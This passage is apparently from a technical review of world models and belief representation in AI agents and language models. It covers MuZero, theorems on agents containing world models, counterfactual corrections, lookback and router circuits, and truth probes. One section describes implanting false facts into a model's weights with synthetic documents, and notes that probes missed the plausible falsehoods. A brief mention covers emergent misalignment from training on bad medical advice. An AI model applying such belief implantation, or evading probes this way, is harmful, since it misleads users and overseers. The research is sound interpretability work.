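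*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei et al., 2024) added a decoder during training to show the states MuZero imagines. These states became less accurate as rollouts grew longer and were better in board games than in Atari games. MuZero still played well because planning corrected some of the errors. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model's predictions are accurate for actions its policy rarely takes.

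### Imagined states in written form

A language model can serve as a world model by writing the next observation as text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents models that do this for terminals, websites, phone apps and four other kinds of digital environment. Their training data included more than 10 million recorded interactions. When an agent taps "Buy Now" on a product page, the model writes the code for the checkout screen that should follow. The model's instructions can also add a hypothetical condition. For example, if the computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, a large installation should fail partway through.

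Training an agent to predict observations can also help when the agent never writes out its predictions. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with ordinary reinforcement learning and also trained it to predict the observations recorded after each action in its attempts at a task. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, adding the prediction training raised the average success rate of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 70.0% to 77.9%. With a stronger reinforcement learning method, the gain was smaller, from 87.6% to 90.4%.

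During the test, the agent produced its actions without any written rollouts, so the improvement must come from changes the extra training made to the policy. We can't tell from Lu and colleagues' success rates whether the policy now represents the next observation internally before it acts.

### Does a capable agent have to contain a world model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents of a certain kind must have an internal model.

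The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of each action's effects must stay constant. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent must also be deterministic, always making the same choice in the same circumstances.

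Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and observe its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal (δ = 0). If the agent achieves half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the limit rises only to 0.092.

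The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can turn left or right, and then presses the button ten times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it turned right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 2, turning right gives the better chance of success, 62%. When r is 3, turning left is better, at 65%. An optimal agent therefore switches from right to left at r = 3, and an observer can see this from its first turn, before it presses the button. A switch at r = 3 implies that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and using more presses narrows this range.

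Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not contain such a model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. Nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

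The theorem is about information in the agent's policy, meaning its choices across all the goals it could receive. Those choices depend on the agent's activations, so the activations must carry the information in some form. But a linear probe might not be able to read it, and the agent might never run its world model forward to compare actions. Richens and colleagues note that the result doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, for example whether the agent plans with it.

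### Are the theorem's assumptions realistic?

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate. The paper also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem assumes.

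The requirement that an agent be competent at every goal is harder to defend. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), universal agents are generally unattainable in a world much larger than the agent, and real competence is local. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) weakens the requirement and proves a similar result for agents that do well on average over a set of diagnostic goals.

Those goals are unusual. An agent that has to bet on how often a door will open in ten presses is being asked almost directly for the probability that a press opens it. The goals also set no time limit, so the agent can return to the button by any route, however long. Its first turn is the only choice that requires knowing the probability.

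Agents in reinforcement learning more often maximise a single reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer can learn about the environment from the policy of such an agent. The authors' explanation on LessWrong gives the intuition. In almost every environment, exactly one action is best in each state, so learning the best of k actions in each of N states provides

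N log₂ k bits.

For 20 states and 5 actions, specifying which action an agent takes in each state requires about 46 bits. The environment consists of 100 lists of probabilities, one for each pair of state and action, and an exact description would take infinitely many bits. An agent can therefore be perfect at one ordinary task while its choices reveal only part of a world model.

### Predicting the world or predicting one's own experience

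A network may also predict future observations well without being able to predict the effects of arbitrary actions. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the stream of actions and observations that a particular agent and its environment produce together.

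Their example amounts to a hidden coin. One action tosses it again, another leaves it alone, and after either action the agent receives an unreliable reading of heads or tails. Suppose each reading is right 80% of the time. The probability of heads is then 80% after one reading of heads, 94% after two, and 98.5% after three. Since an agent could leave the coin alone for any number of turns, a complete environment model needs infinitely many states to distinguish these beliefs.

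Now suppose the agent always tosses the coin, leaves it alone once or twice, and then tosses it again. It never gets more than three readings of the same toss, so a finite number of states is enough to predict everything it will do and see. A network trained on this agent's records doesn't need to represent the belief that would follow ten readings of one toss, because the records never contain that many.

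Researchers who find a compact set of states in a network therefore need to check which model the states belong to. The labels in the Sokoban study raised the same issue, because they covered only pushes that the agent went on to make. To test for an environment model, researchers have to check what the network predicts for actions the agent would not normally take, and MuZero's predictions were weak for those actions.

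### Two worlds that produce the same records

*What Capable Agents Must Know* notes that even a perfect model of an environment's transition probabilities does not in general determine counterfactuals. *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves this for world models trained on factual transitions, which are records of what followed the one action taken on each occasion.

The central example has two actions, A and B, and a hidden disturbance U, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Action A produces the outcome U. Action B would also have produced U in a "matching" world, but would have produced 1 − U in a "mirrored" world. In both worlds, each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two worlds can't be distinguished from records of what happened, however many records there are.

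Suppose someone takes action A and the outcome is 0.9. Action B would have led to 0.9 in the matching world but to 0.1 in the mirrored world. Telling the worlds apart would require records of both actions under the same disturbance, but each occasion happens only once, so more data or a larger network doesn't help.

A model that generates outcomes from random noise could answer a counterfactual question by inferring which noise value fits the observed outcome, keeping that value, and changing the action, as in Pearl's three steps. Factual training doesn't determine the answer, because it only checks that each action produces the right distribution of outcomes. If we relabel every noise value u as 1 − u for action B alone, all the model's ordinary predictions stay the same, but its counterfactual answer changes from 0.9 to 0.1.

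Answering this question therefore requires information beyond the record of what happened. A simulator can replay one occasion with a different action, as Zhang and colleagues did for driving. Knowing how the disturbance acts can also be enough. If nothing hidden affects the outcome, there are no hidden conditions to keep the same when comparing the two actions.

Better training can still improve performance on counterfactual tests. *Causal-JEPA* describes a joint-embedding model that learns by predicting hidden information about some objects from the other objects in the scene. In visual reasoning experiments, this training raised counterfactual performance by about 20 percentage points over the same design with no objects hidden. The proof still limits what records alone can establish, so a good score on one test does not guarantee correct answers in a world where the disturbance works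 differently.

### Reusing the surprise

For many physical systems, a simple correction provides a good answer. Let μ(z, a) be the model's average prediction for action a from state z. If the system took action a and ended up in state z_next, the estimate for another action a′ is

z_next + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a).

This is the observed outcome plus the difference between the predictions for the two actions. The boat from the first section was commanded to move 2 m east and ended up 3 m east. If currents average out to zero, the model predicts +2 for that command and −1 for a command of 1 m west. The estimate is 3 + (−1) − 2 = 0, so under the westward command the boat would have ended up where it started. The correction adds the 1 m prediction error from the first command to the prediction for the second. It agrees with Pearl's procedure but doesn't require identifying the current.

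It works here because the current moves the boat by the same amount whatever the command. In most physical systems this is only approximately true, since a different command takes the boat to a different place, where the current may differ. Over a short time h, however, the change in position is

h × (effect of the action + effect of the disturbance) + terms of order h².

Subtracting the results of two actions under the same disturbance cancels the disturbance's main effect. The remaining error is at most of order h², and *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no method with the same information can reliably make it shrink faster.

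The paper tested the correction on four simulators: a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a robot arm and a container of moving liquid. Fixed encoders turned images into latent states, and a predictor learned from about 8,000 factual episodes for each simulator. Replaying the same disturbance in the simulator with other actions gave the true counterfactual outcomes, which were used for scoring but not for training. The table shows how much of the variation in those outcomes each method explained. A negative score means the method did worse than always guessing the average.

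| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Trained world model alone | 38–46% |
| True simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49–51% |
| Observed outcome, copied without change | 7–44% |
| Correction with the outcome of a different disturbance | −15% to 6% |
| Correction with the observed outcome | 86–96% |

The corrected model beat even the true simulator, because the simulator had no information about which disturbance had occurred. The result with the wrong outcome confirms that the gain came from the particular event. The highest scores came from applying the correction to physical quantities such as joint angles, which a separate network trained on labelled images had to extract. The correction still explained 73–94% when applied directly to the image features. An underwater vehicle was harder and needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

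Better counterfactuals also led to better choices. In another test, a planner saw one outcome and had to find the command that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of cases with the correction and 9–25% without it. The world model was the same in both conditions. Its latent state did not contain the counterfactual outcome, which came from an addition and a subtraction outside the network.

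### When the correction fails

The correction can make predictions worse if the disturbance changes how strongly an action works. Suppose the boat's extra metre came from an engine that is accurate on average but overshot by half on this trip. As in the first section, a command of 1 m west would then have taken the boat to −1.5. The model's average prediction of −1 is off by 0.5 m, while the corrected estimate, still 0, is off by 1.5 m.

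In the robot hand simulator, a fault of this kind reduced the variation explained by the corrected model to 6–11% when the correction used image features. The uncorrected model explained 41–42%. When the correction used physical quantities, the corrected model's score fell below zero.

Contact causes a similar problem. A robot pushing a block may touch it under one command and miss it under another, so the surprise from the first command is of little use in predicting the result of the second. For the block's velocity, the correction did worse than ignoring the outcome, even when it used exact averages from the simulator.

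How the boat is described also matters. Adding and subtracting its positions would move the boat, but adding and subtracting images of it pixel by pixel produces a dark imprint and a blurred copy.

The records must also contain enough information to infer the true effects of the actions. If a skipper feels the current and steers against it, strong currents and strong steering occur together in the data. A model without data on the current will then attribute part of the current's effect to the steering.

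Even a correct counterfactual may not help with the next decision. When the same fault lasted through three successive moves, the correction raised planning success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each move had a new disturbance, it made little difference, and without any disturbance it lowered success by 4 to 15 points.

Factual records can show signs of some of these failures. For example, if larger commands produce more widely scattered outcomes, the disturbance probably scales the command. But records can't show that the correction is safe, because they look the same in the matching world and the mirrored world. The correction gives 0.9 in both, which is right in the matching world, but the true answer in the mirrored world is 0.1. To rely on the correction, someone needs to know how the disturbance acts, have a simulator, or try two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

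## How does a language model keep a hypothetical apart from the facts?

A language model's input often describes a hypothetical state alongside facts that contradict it. Suppose a text reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The second sentence could also be "Anna believes the cup is green" or "If things were different, the cup would be green." The model should answer "blue" when asked about the real cup and "green" when asked about the painted, believed or supposed one. To do this, it has to store both colours, track which context each belongs to, and produce the right one.

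### Looking back for what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this tracking with short stories about two characters. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked the same about Bob, because the instructions say that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 95% of such questions correctly.

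According to the researchers, the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering label, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer get "first" labels, and Carla, the cup and coffee get "second" labels. The model then uses copies of these labels to find the answer, in steps the researchers call lookbacks.

A lookback needs two copies of the same label. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token together with some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is at a later token where the model needs that information. The attention mechanism connects the two. It computes a list of numbers q from the activation at the later token and a list k from the activation at each earlier token, and the weight on an earlier token is proportional to

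exp(q · k / √d),

where d is the length of the lists. A pointer and an address that come from the same label give a large q · k, so attention concentrates on the matching token and copies the payload from it.

The question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

1. While processing the story, the model copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload is coffee's own label, "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt as pointers. The pointers match the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the label "second drink".
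2. This label now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the label stored at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

The story comes before the question, and a transformer's earlier positions can't use information from later ones, so the story has to be processed without access to the question. Labelled facts are useful whichever question follows.

The strongest evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the answer to the same question is "tea". They then copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the run on the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation carries the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer",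 which is wrong for both stories. The lookback account predicts this, because at those layers the copied activation carries the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

Some stories add the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions," so Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model handles this case with a third lookback, which uses a label created at the sentence about who can see whom. They patched activations from a story in which one character sees the other into a story in which the character doesn't. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both places together, as we would expect if the sentence holds an address,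 the later tokens hold a pointer, and the two have to match.

It is less clear what this third lookback retrieves. The results fit a payload that contains the observed character's label, but Prakash and colleagues note that they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters. They also chose models that do the task well and analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so lookbacks may not explain what weaker models do. Gemma-3-27B, for example, answered 53% of the questions correctly in stories without sentences about visibility and 39% in stories with them.

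### A slot for the colour and a router for the question

Characters in these stories may lack a belief about a container, but none of them believes something false. The cup that is blue but that Anna thinks is green is a harder case, because the text gives the same cup two colours. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts like this and asked them to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Their main experiments used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families.

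The researchers argue that the model uses two components to keep a hypothetical apart from the facts. A "value slot" at the colour token stores the colour, and a "router" at the end of the question selects the context from which the model takes its answer. Both are learned subspaces, small sets of directions that they found with distributed alignment search.

Researchers tested the slot by training a subspace so that swapping it between two texts changed the model's answers about the character's belief. The same swap also changed answers about reality, 89–95% as strongly. The slot therefore holds "green" or "blue" without marking the colour as believed or real. A linear probe at the same token in one model distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly, so the token does carry that information, but outside the slot.

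The router test used a question with no context, "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour. The researchers took a few dimensions of the activation from another text, such as "Anna believes the bowl is brown", and copied them into the end of this question. The answer would become "brown" if those dimensions carried a colour, or "green", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if they selected a context. In every case, the answer changed to the cup's believed colour. The reverse edit turned questions about belief into questions about reality just as reliably.

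The model used separate routers for belief and reality. Substituting one for the other produced at most 28% of the effect of the correct router.

Copying activations between texts might switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed each router from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing the wrong router, or a random subspace of the same size, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model normally relies on the routers.

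A text can also imply a belief without stating it. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol sees, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. Adding a similar clause to a text that states a belief changed at most 5% of answers. Yet a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74–97% of the full effect in models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions). The model therefore seems to store both kinds of belief in the same slot, with an extra step for inferred beliefs.

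That extra step may be the visibility lookback, but Steele and colleagues did not locate its circuit. They also suggest that the router may be close to a lookback's pointer. Checking this would require editing the lists q that attention computes, whereas their experiments edited the residual stream.

### Paintings, beliefs and suppositions

Formal semantics, a tradition in philosophy and linguistics, treats paintings, beliefs and suppositions as different things. It analyzes a counterfactual as a claim about other possible worlds, and "yesterday" as a shift in the time being discussed. A peculiarity of beliefs is that they depend on how a thing is described. Anna can believe that the cup is green without believing that Ben's birthday present is green, even if the cup is the present. Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces instead describes all of these as one operation, in which a phrase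 opens a partial "space" and assigns values within it.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, asked which of these descriptions fits language models better. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B on nine kinds of context, including paintings, films, dreams, beliefs, the past and suppositions. Each text gave the cup's real colour and another colour, and ended with "Consider the cup." In Qwen, probes at that last word recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painted colour 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen therefore represents both colours when the cup is mentioned again.

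The researchers first tried to control the choice between them with a hand-built direction, the difference between the average activations for the painting and for reality. Steering Qwen along this direction switched its answer in 48% of cases. That sounds useful, but 20 random directions of the same strength switched between 16% and 58%. Swapping the activation along the hand-built direction between two texts did no better than a random swap either, while learned directions worked well:

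| What the researchers swapped in Qwen | Answers that switched to the painted colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| The hand-built direction | 58.3% |
| One learned direction | 88.3% |
| Two learned directions | 96.7% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

They then trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as suppositions, and applied it unchanged to the others. To score the result, they used a transfer index:

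(F_other − F_random) / (F_own − F_random).

F_other is the share of answers that switch when the subspace is applied to a new kind of context, F_own is the share when it is applied to the kind it was trained on, and F_random is the share for a random subspace of the same size. If these shares are 80%, 100% and 30%, the index is (80 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 0.71. An index of 0 means that the subspace transfers no better than a random one, and 1 means that it works as well in the new kind of context as in the kind it was trained on.

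The average index was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3, all above the 0.7 threshold that Steele and colleagues had set in advance for counting a mechanism as shared. Qwen and Falcon3 passed only narrowly, and the lowest of their three training runs fell below the threshold, at 0.67 for Qwen and 0.66 for Falcon3. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well. A subspace trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, switching 81–90% of answers.

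This transfer may have a less interesting explanation. The researchers edited Qwen at layer 34 of 36, after the layers that do most to write the colours to the output. A subspace so close to the output might simply contain the word the model is about to produce, which would be the same for a painting, a belief or a supposition. One control is partial evidence against this. When the researchers copied the router's activation from a text about a painting with other colours, the model gave the cup's own painted colour, and it produced the other text's colour at most 13% of the time. However, they describe this control only for paintings, not for transfer between kinds of context. The Pythia result is also some evidence against this explanation, because transfer was at least as high there with edits further from the output, at layer 19 of 32.

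The shared subspace still reflects differences in meaning. Probes trained to identify one kind of context worked better on similar kinds, such as the past and yesterday, than on dissimilar ones. Beliefs were no further from suppositions than from other kinds of context, which fits Fauconnier's view. But none of the texts tested the peculiarity of belief that the example of Ben's present illustrates, so the result doesn't show that the models handle it correctly.

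"Alice used to believe the cup was blue" combines two contexts, past and belief, and the past belief may differ from Alice's present one. In larger models, past and present beliefs shared a value slot but had separate routers, and neither router affected answers about the other kind of belief. Steele and colleagues suggest that belief and reality have separate routers because contexts other than reality share a mechanism that reality doesn't use. This doesn't explain why two kinds of belief would have separate routers. The two results also come from different models, so it isn't yet clear how they fit together.

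In one combination, the models mostly failed to distinguish what a person might believe from what the person does believe. When a text said that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, the models gave red 40–96% of the probability even when asked what the person might believe.

### Reporting a colour and applying a rule to it

A model might report one colour and use another in its reasoning. Steele and colleagues tested this with a sorting rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown objects to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the recipient it names.

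| Model and subspace | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen, trained on the recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3, trained on the colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3, trained on the recipient | 29% | 100% |

After the first edit, Qwen can report that a blue cup is red and still send it to Anna. Checking only the reported colour would wrongly suggest that the edit had changed the colour the model uses for every purpose. Pythia couldn't apply the rule even without an edit, so it provides no evidence either way.

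Steele and colleagues interpret this as a cause of unfaithful explanations, in which a model's stated reasons don't match the computation behind its answer. A more modest reading is that the edits to Qwen, at layer 34 of 36, may have come after the model had applied the rule, too late for the changed colour to affect the recipient. In Falcon3, edits at layer 13 of 22 that changed the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. Repeating the Qwen experiment at earlier layers would show how much of the separation depends on where the edits are made.

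### How much can a learned subspace prove?

Most of this evidence depends on learned subspaces, so it is open to the objection from the first section that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used such maps to match even the smallest trained Pythia models to an algorithm for a task those models can't do. Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity of the map gives information that the score alone doesn't.

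Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem in this form, but researchers may then miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly, as linear probes for black and white discs missed the board in Othello. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

Both papers on the router use linear subspaces and compare them with random ones. They also cite results that the training didn't aim for. For example, the supposition subspace also works on beliefs, and the belief slot changes answers about reality, though neither was trained to do so. The removal experiment is even stronger evidence, because it takes something out of an ordinary run and doesn't require finding a replacement that produces the right answer.

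Even with these controls, the tests are narrow. The researchers tested the cross-context transfer and the sorting rule only on models with about 3 billion parameters, and the sorting result is based on one rule. Nearly all the texts follow short templates about a few colours. The painting router also worked when the researchers replaced "in the painting" with phrases such as "the painting depicts", but they haven't tested it on natural text. Much larger models such as GPT-4o keep the colours apart in their answers, but outside researchers can't access their activations, so we don't know whether these models do it the same way.

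### Is supposing different from believing?

The router explains how a model can answer "green" about the painting and "blue" about the cup, but not whether the model represents one of the colours as true. Researchers study this with truth probes, which are linear probes trained to distinguish activations for true statements from activations for false ones. If a model represents suppositions differently from beliefs, a truth probe should still give "the cup is green" a low score when the model is only supposing it.

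Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how earlier sentences affect the output of such probes. One prompt includes the question of whether New York's shortest days fall in December or June, along with the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in that hemisphere's winter. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained on statements without premises gave conclusions an average probability of 50% on their own, 78% after supporting premises and 24% after contradicting premises.

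The probe also responded to premises that should have made no difference. Random characters in place of the premises moved its reading about as much, on average, as the real premises did. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved this error. So a change in a truth probe's reading doesn't necessarily mean the model has drawn an inference from the context.

Some prompts labelled a premise as incorrect. A model that relies on its own assessment of the premise should ignore the label, while a model that goes by the text should stop supporting the conclusion. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that the instruction-tuned one depended more on the label in later layers. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent a prompt's assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

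Schouten and colleagues also edited Llama-2-13B's activations for the premises. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the probe's reading for conclusions that followed from it, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the reading for conclusions that it contradicted. The direction therefore has some influence on how the model processes later sentences. They measured this with the same probe, so the experiment doesn't show how much the edits change the model's answers.

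### Playing a character who is wrong

In role-play, a model asserts things that are true only for its character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play Charles Darwin and 14 other historical characters. The researchers scored false statements that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that light waves travel through an invisible aether. On their scale, ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

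In every test, a prompt alone made the model adopt the character's identity. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts and examples changed the model's output but had little effect on its representation of truth. They then compared three kinds of extra training. The first used answers written in character. The second, called character training, also taught the model a written description of the character's outlook. The third used bad medical advice, which can make a model harmful in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

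| Extra training | Rise in truth score | Stands by the claim when challenged | Uses the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only loosely comparable with the others because its truth score comes from different statements, false claims such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, the model trained on answers in character usually withdrew the character's false claims when a user replied that many experts disagree, often while staying in character. We would expect this from a model that kept the character's beliefs apart from the facts.

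The probes did detect a smaller effect, in that false statements the character would have accepted scored higher than similar ones the character would have rejected. The scores also weakly predicted behaviour. The model defended about 7% of statements that scored well below average and 27% of those that scored well above it.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B scripts of conversations in which the assistant gradually claims to be conscious, or to be a god. After each turn, they added a yes-or-no question, once with each answer, and compared the truth probe's scores for the two answers. At first, the factual answer scored higher. By the end, the order had reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for questions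 about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

A truth probe may track the answer the model is expected to give, which is usually also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues showed this by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly, which reversed the probe's scores. They then trained a new probe on examples that included opposite day, so that it had to separate truth from expected answers, at least in that case. Its scores still reversed during the conversations.

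The effect was much weaker when the prompt contained a science fiction story clearly presented as fiction. In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung back and forth as the sides took turns. So the scores seem to depend on the role the model is playing at that moment.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. They tested different models, and Sturgeon and colleagues had the model play a well-known character whose views belong to another century. In Lampinen and colleagues' scripts, the assistant makes the strange claims about itself over several turns, without playing a historical figure. The results could also differ because the two groups trained their probes on different statements. Sturgeon and colleagues checked one possible cause, whether the statement appears in the user's turn or the assistant's, and found that it made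 little difference to their results.

### False facts in a prompt and in the weights

A prompt can also present a falsehood as fact, without assigning a role. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this with training the falsehood into a model's weights. One of their falsehoods was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions of the prompt and used the most effective one. For training, they used 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true.

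Both methods made Llama 3.3 70B use the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Under both methods, standard truth probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims, such as a different law of gravity.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model, either by telling it to answer from common sense and first principles or by having a second model argue against the claim. The model often stopped asserting falsehoods that came from a prompt, but it usually kept asserting those that came from training. A standard probe can therefore classify a falsehood in a prompt as true even though the model readily drops it, much as a person drops a supposition.

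This seems to conflict with the role-play results, in which a prompt barely changed the truth scores of the same Llama model. One explanation is that Slocum and colleagues told the model that the world was a certain way, while Sturgeon and colleagues told it to play someone who believed that. The weak effect of the explicit science fiction story fits this explanation. But the groups used different probes and false statements, and neither compared the two kinds of prompt directly.

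In a stricter probing test, Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false facts and 20 true ones into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They then trained probes to separate true from false statements on all but one topic and tested them on the one left out. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented events from after the end of the model's original training data. For those, the researchers found no direction in the model's activations that separated the falsehood from real knowledge.

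The researchers examined one of these probes and found that it relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and make it less likely to classify a statement as true. The model may therefore represent some implanted falsehoods partly the way it represents hypotheticals. The probe also relied on features that respond to how normal a text seems, for which the researchers offer a simpler explanation. The artificial training documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may be detecting the style of those documents.

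None of these studies connects the truth probes to the router. An experiment could switch the router from reality to the painting and check whether a truth probe's score for "the cup is green" rises. If the score rose, truth probes would be measuring which context the model is answering from. If the score stayed low while the answer changed to "green", the model would be using the painted colour without representing it as true of the cup.

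## How well do language models reason from a false premise?

The slot and router in the previous section help a model choose between two colours already in the text. The answer to most "what if" questions isn't in the text, so the model has to work out what follows from the premise. Researchers have called at least three tasks of this kind "counterfactual", and models are much better at some than at others.

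In the simplest task, a model completes a sentence that begins with a false premise. After "If cats were vegetarians, families would feed them", it should give "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish".

Another task is to predict the effect of a change. Suppose a program takes two numbers, x and r, and returns x + r if x is greater than 15 and r − x otherwise. The model is told that r is 3 and asked what the program returns when x changes from 20 to 10. It only has to run the program with the new x, which gives 3 − 10 = −7.

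A true counterfactual also requires the model to infer something hidden. Suppose the same program received x = 20 and an unknown r, and returned 23. What would it have returned if x had been 10? To get the answer, −7, the model first has to infer from the output that r was 3. This is the abduction step in Pearl's procedure, and it is the only difference between the two questions.

A test that scores only the final answer can't show whether a model ignored a false premise or failed to work out what it implies. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, give the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" Under that premise, the answer is no. A model that ignores the premise will answer yes, because 6 really is divisible by 2. A model that represents the premise but doesn't work out what it implies may also answer yes.

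### Vegetarian cats

In 2022, Li, Yu and Ettinger tested five language models on about 10,000 generated sentences, comparing how likely each model was to continue a sentence with each of two words (*Counterfactual reasoning*, 2023). The table shows how often each model gave the higher probability to the word that fits the supposition, such as "cabbages".

| Model | "If cats were vegetarians…" | "Because cats are carnivores…" | "If cats were vegetarians… In reality…" |
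|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 39.4% |

Every model preferred "cabbages" more often after the supposition than after the true statement. But a model could do this just by raising the probability of "cabbages" whenever "vegetarians" appears nearby. The prompts in the last column test for this by using the phrase "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer while "vegetarians" is still in the text. Only GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell by much, but on a smaller set of handwritten sentences it fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

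Another experiment replaced "cats" with "pets", so the models couldn't rely on knowing what cats eat. Without any context, GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 73.8% of cases. After "If the pets were vegetarians", followed by a sentence about what people actually feed them, the share fell to 47.6%, even though the wording implies that the pets are not vegetarians. After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it fell to 32.2%. GPT-3 therefore responded to the difference between "if" and "because", but the word "vegetarians" had a larger effect.

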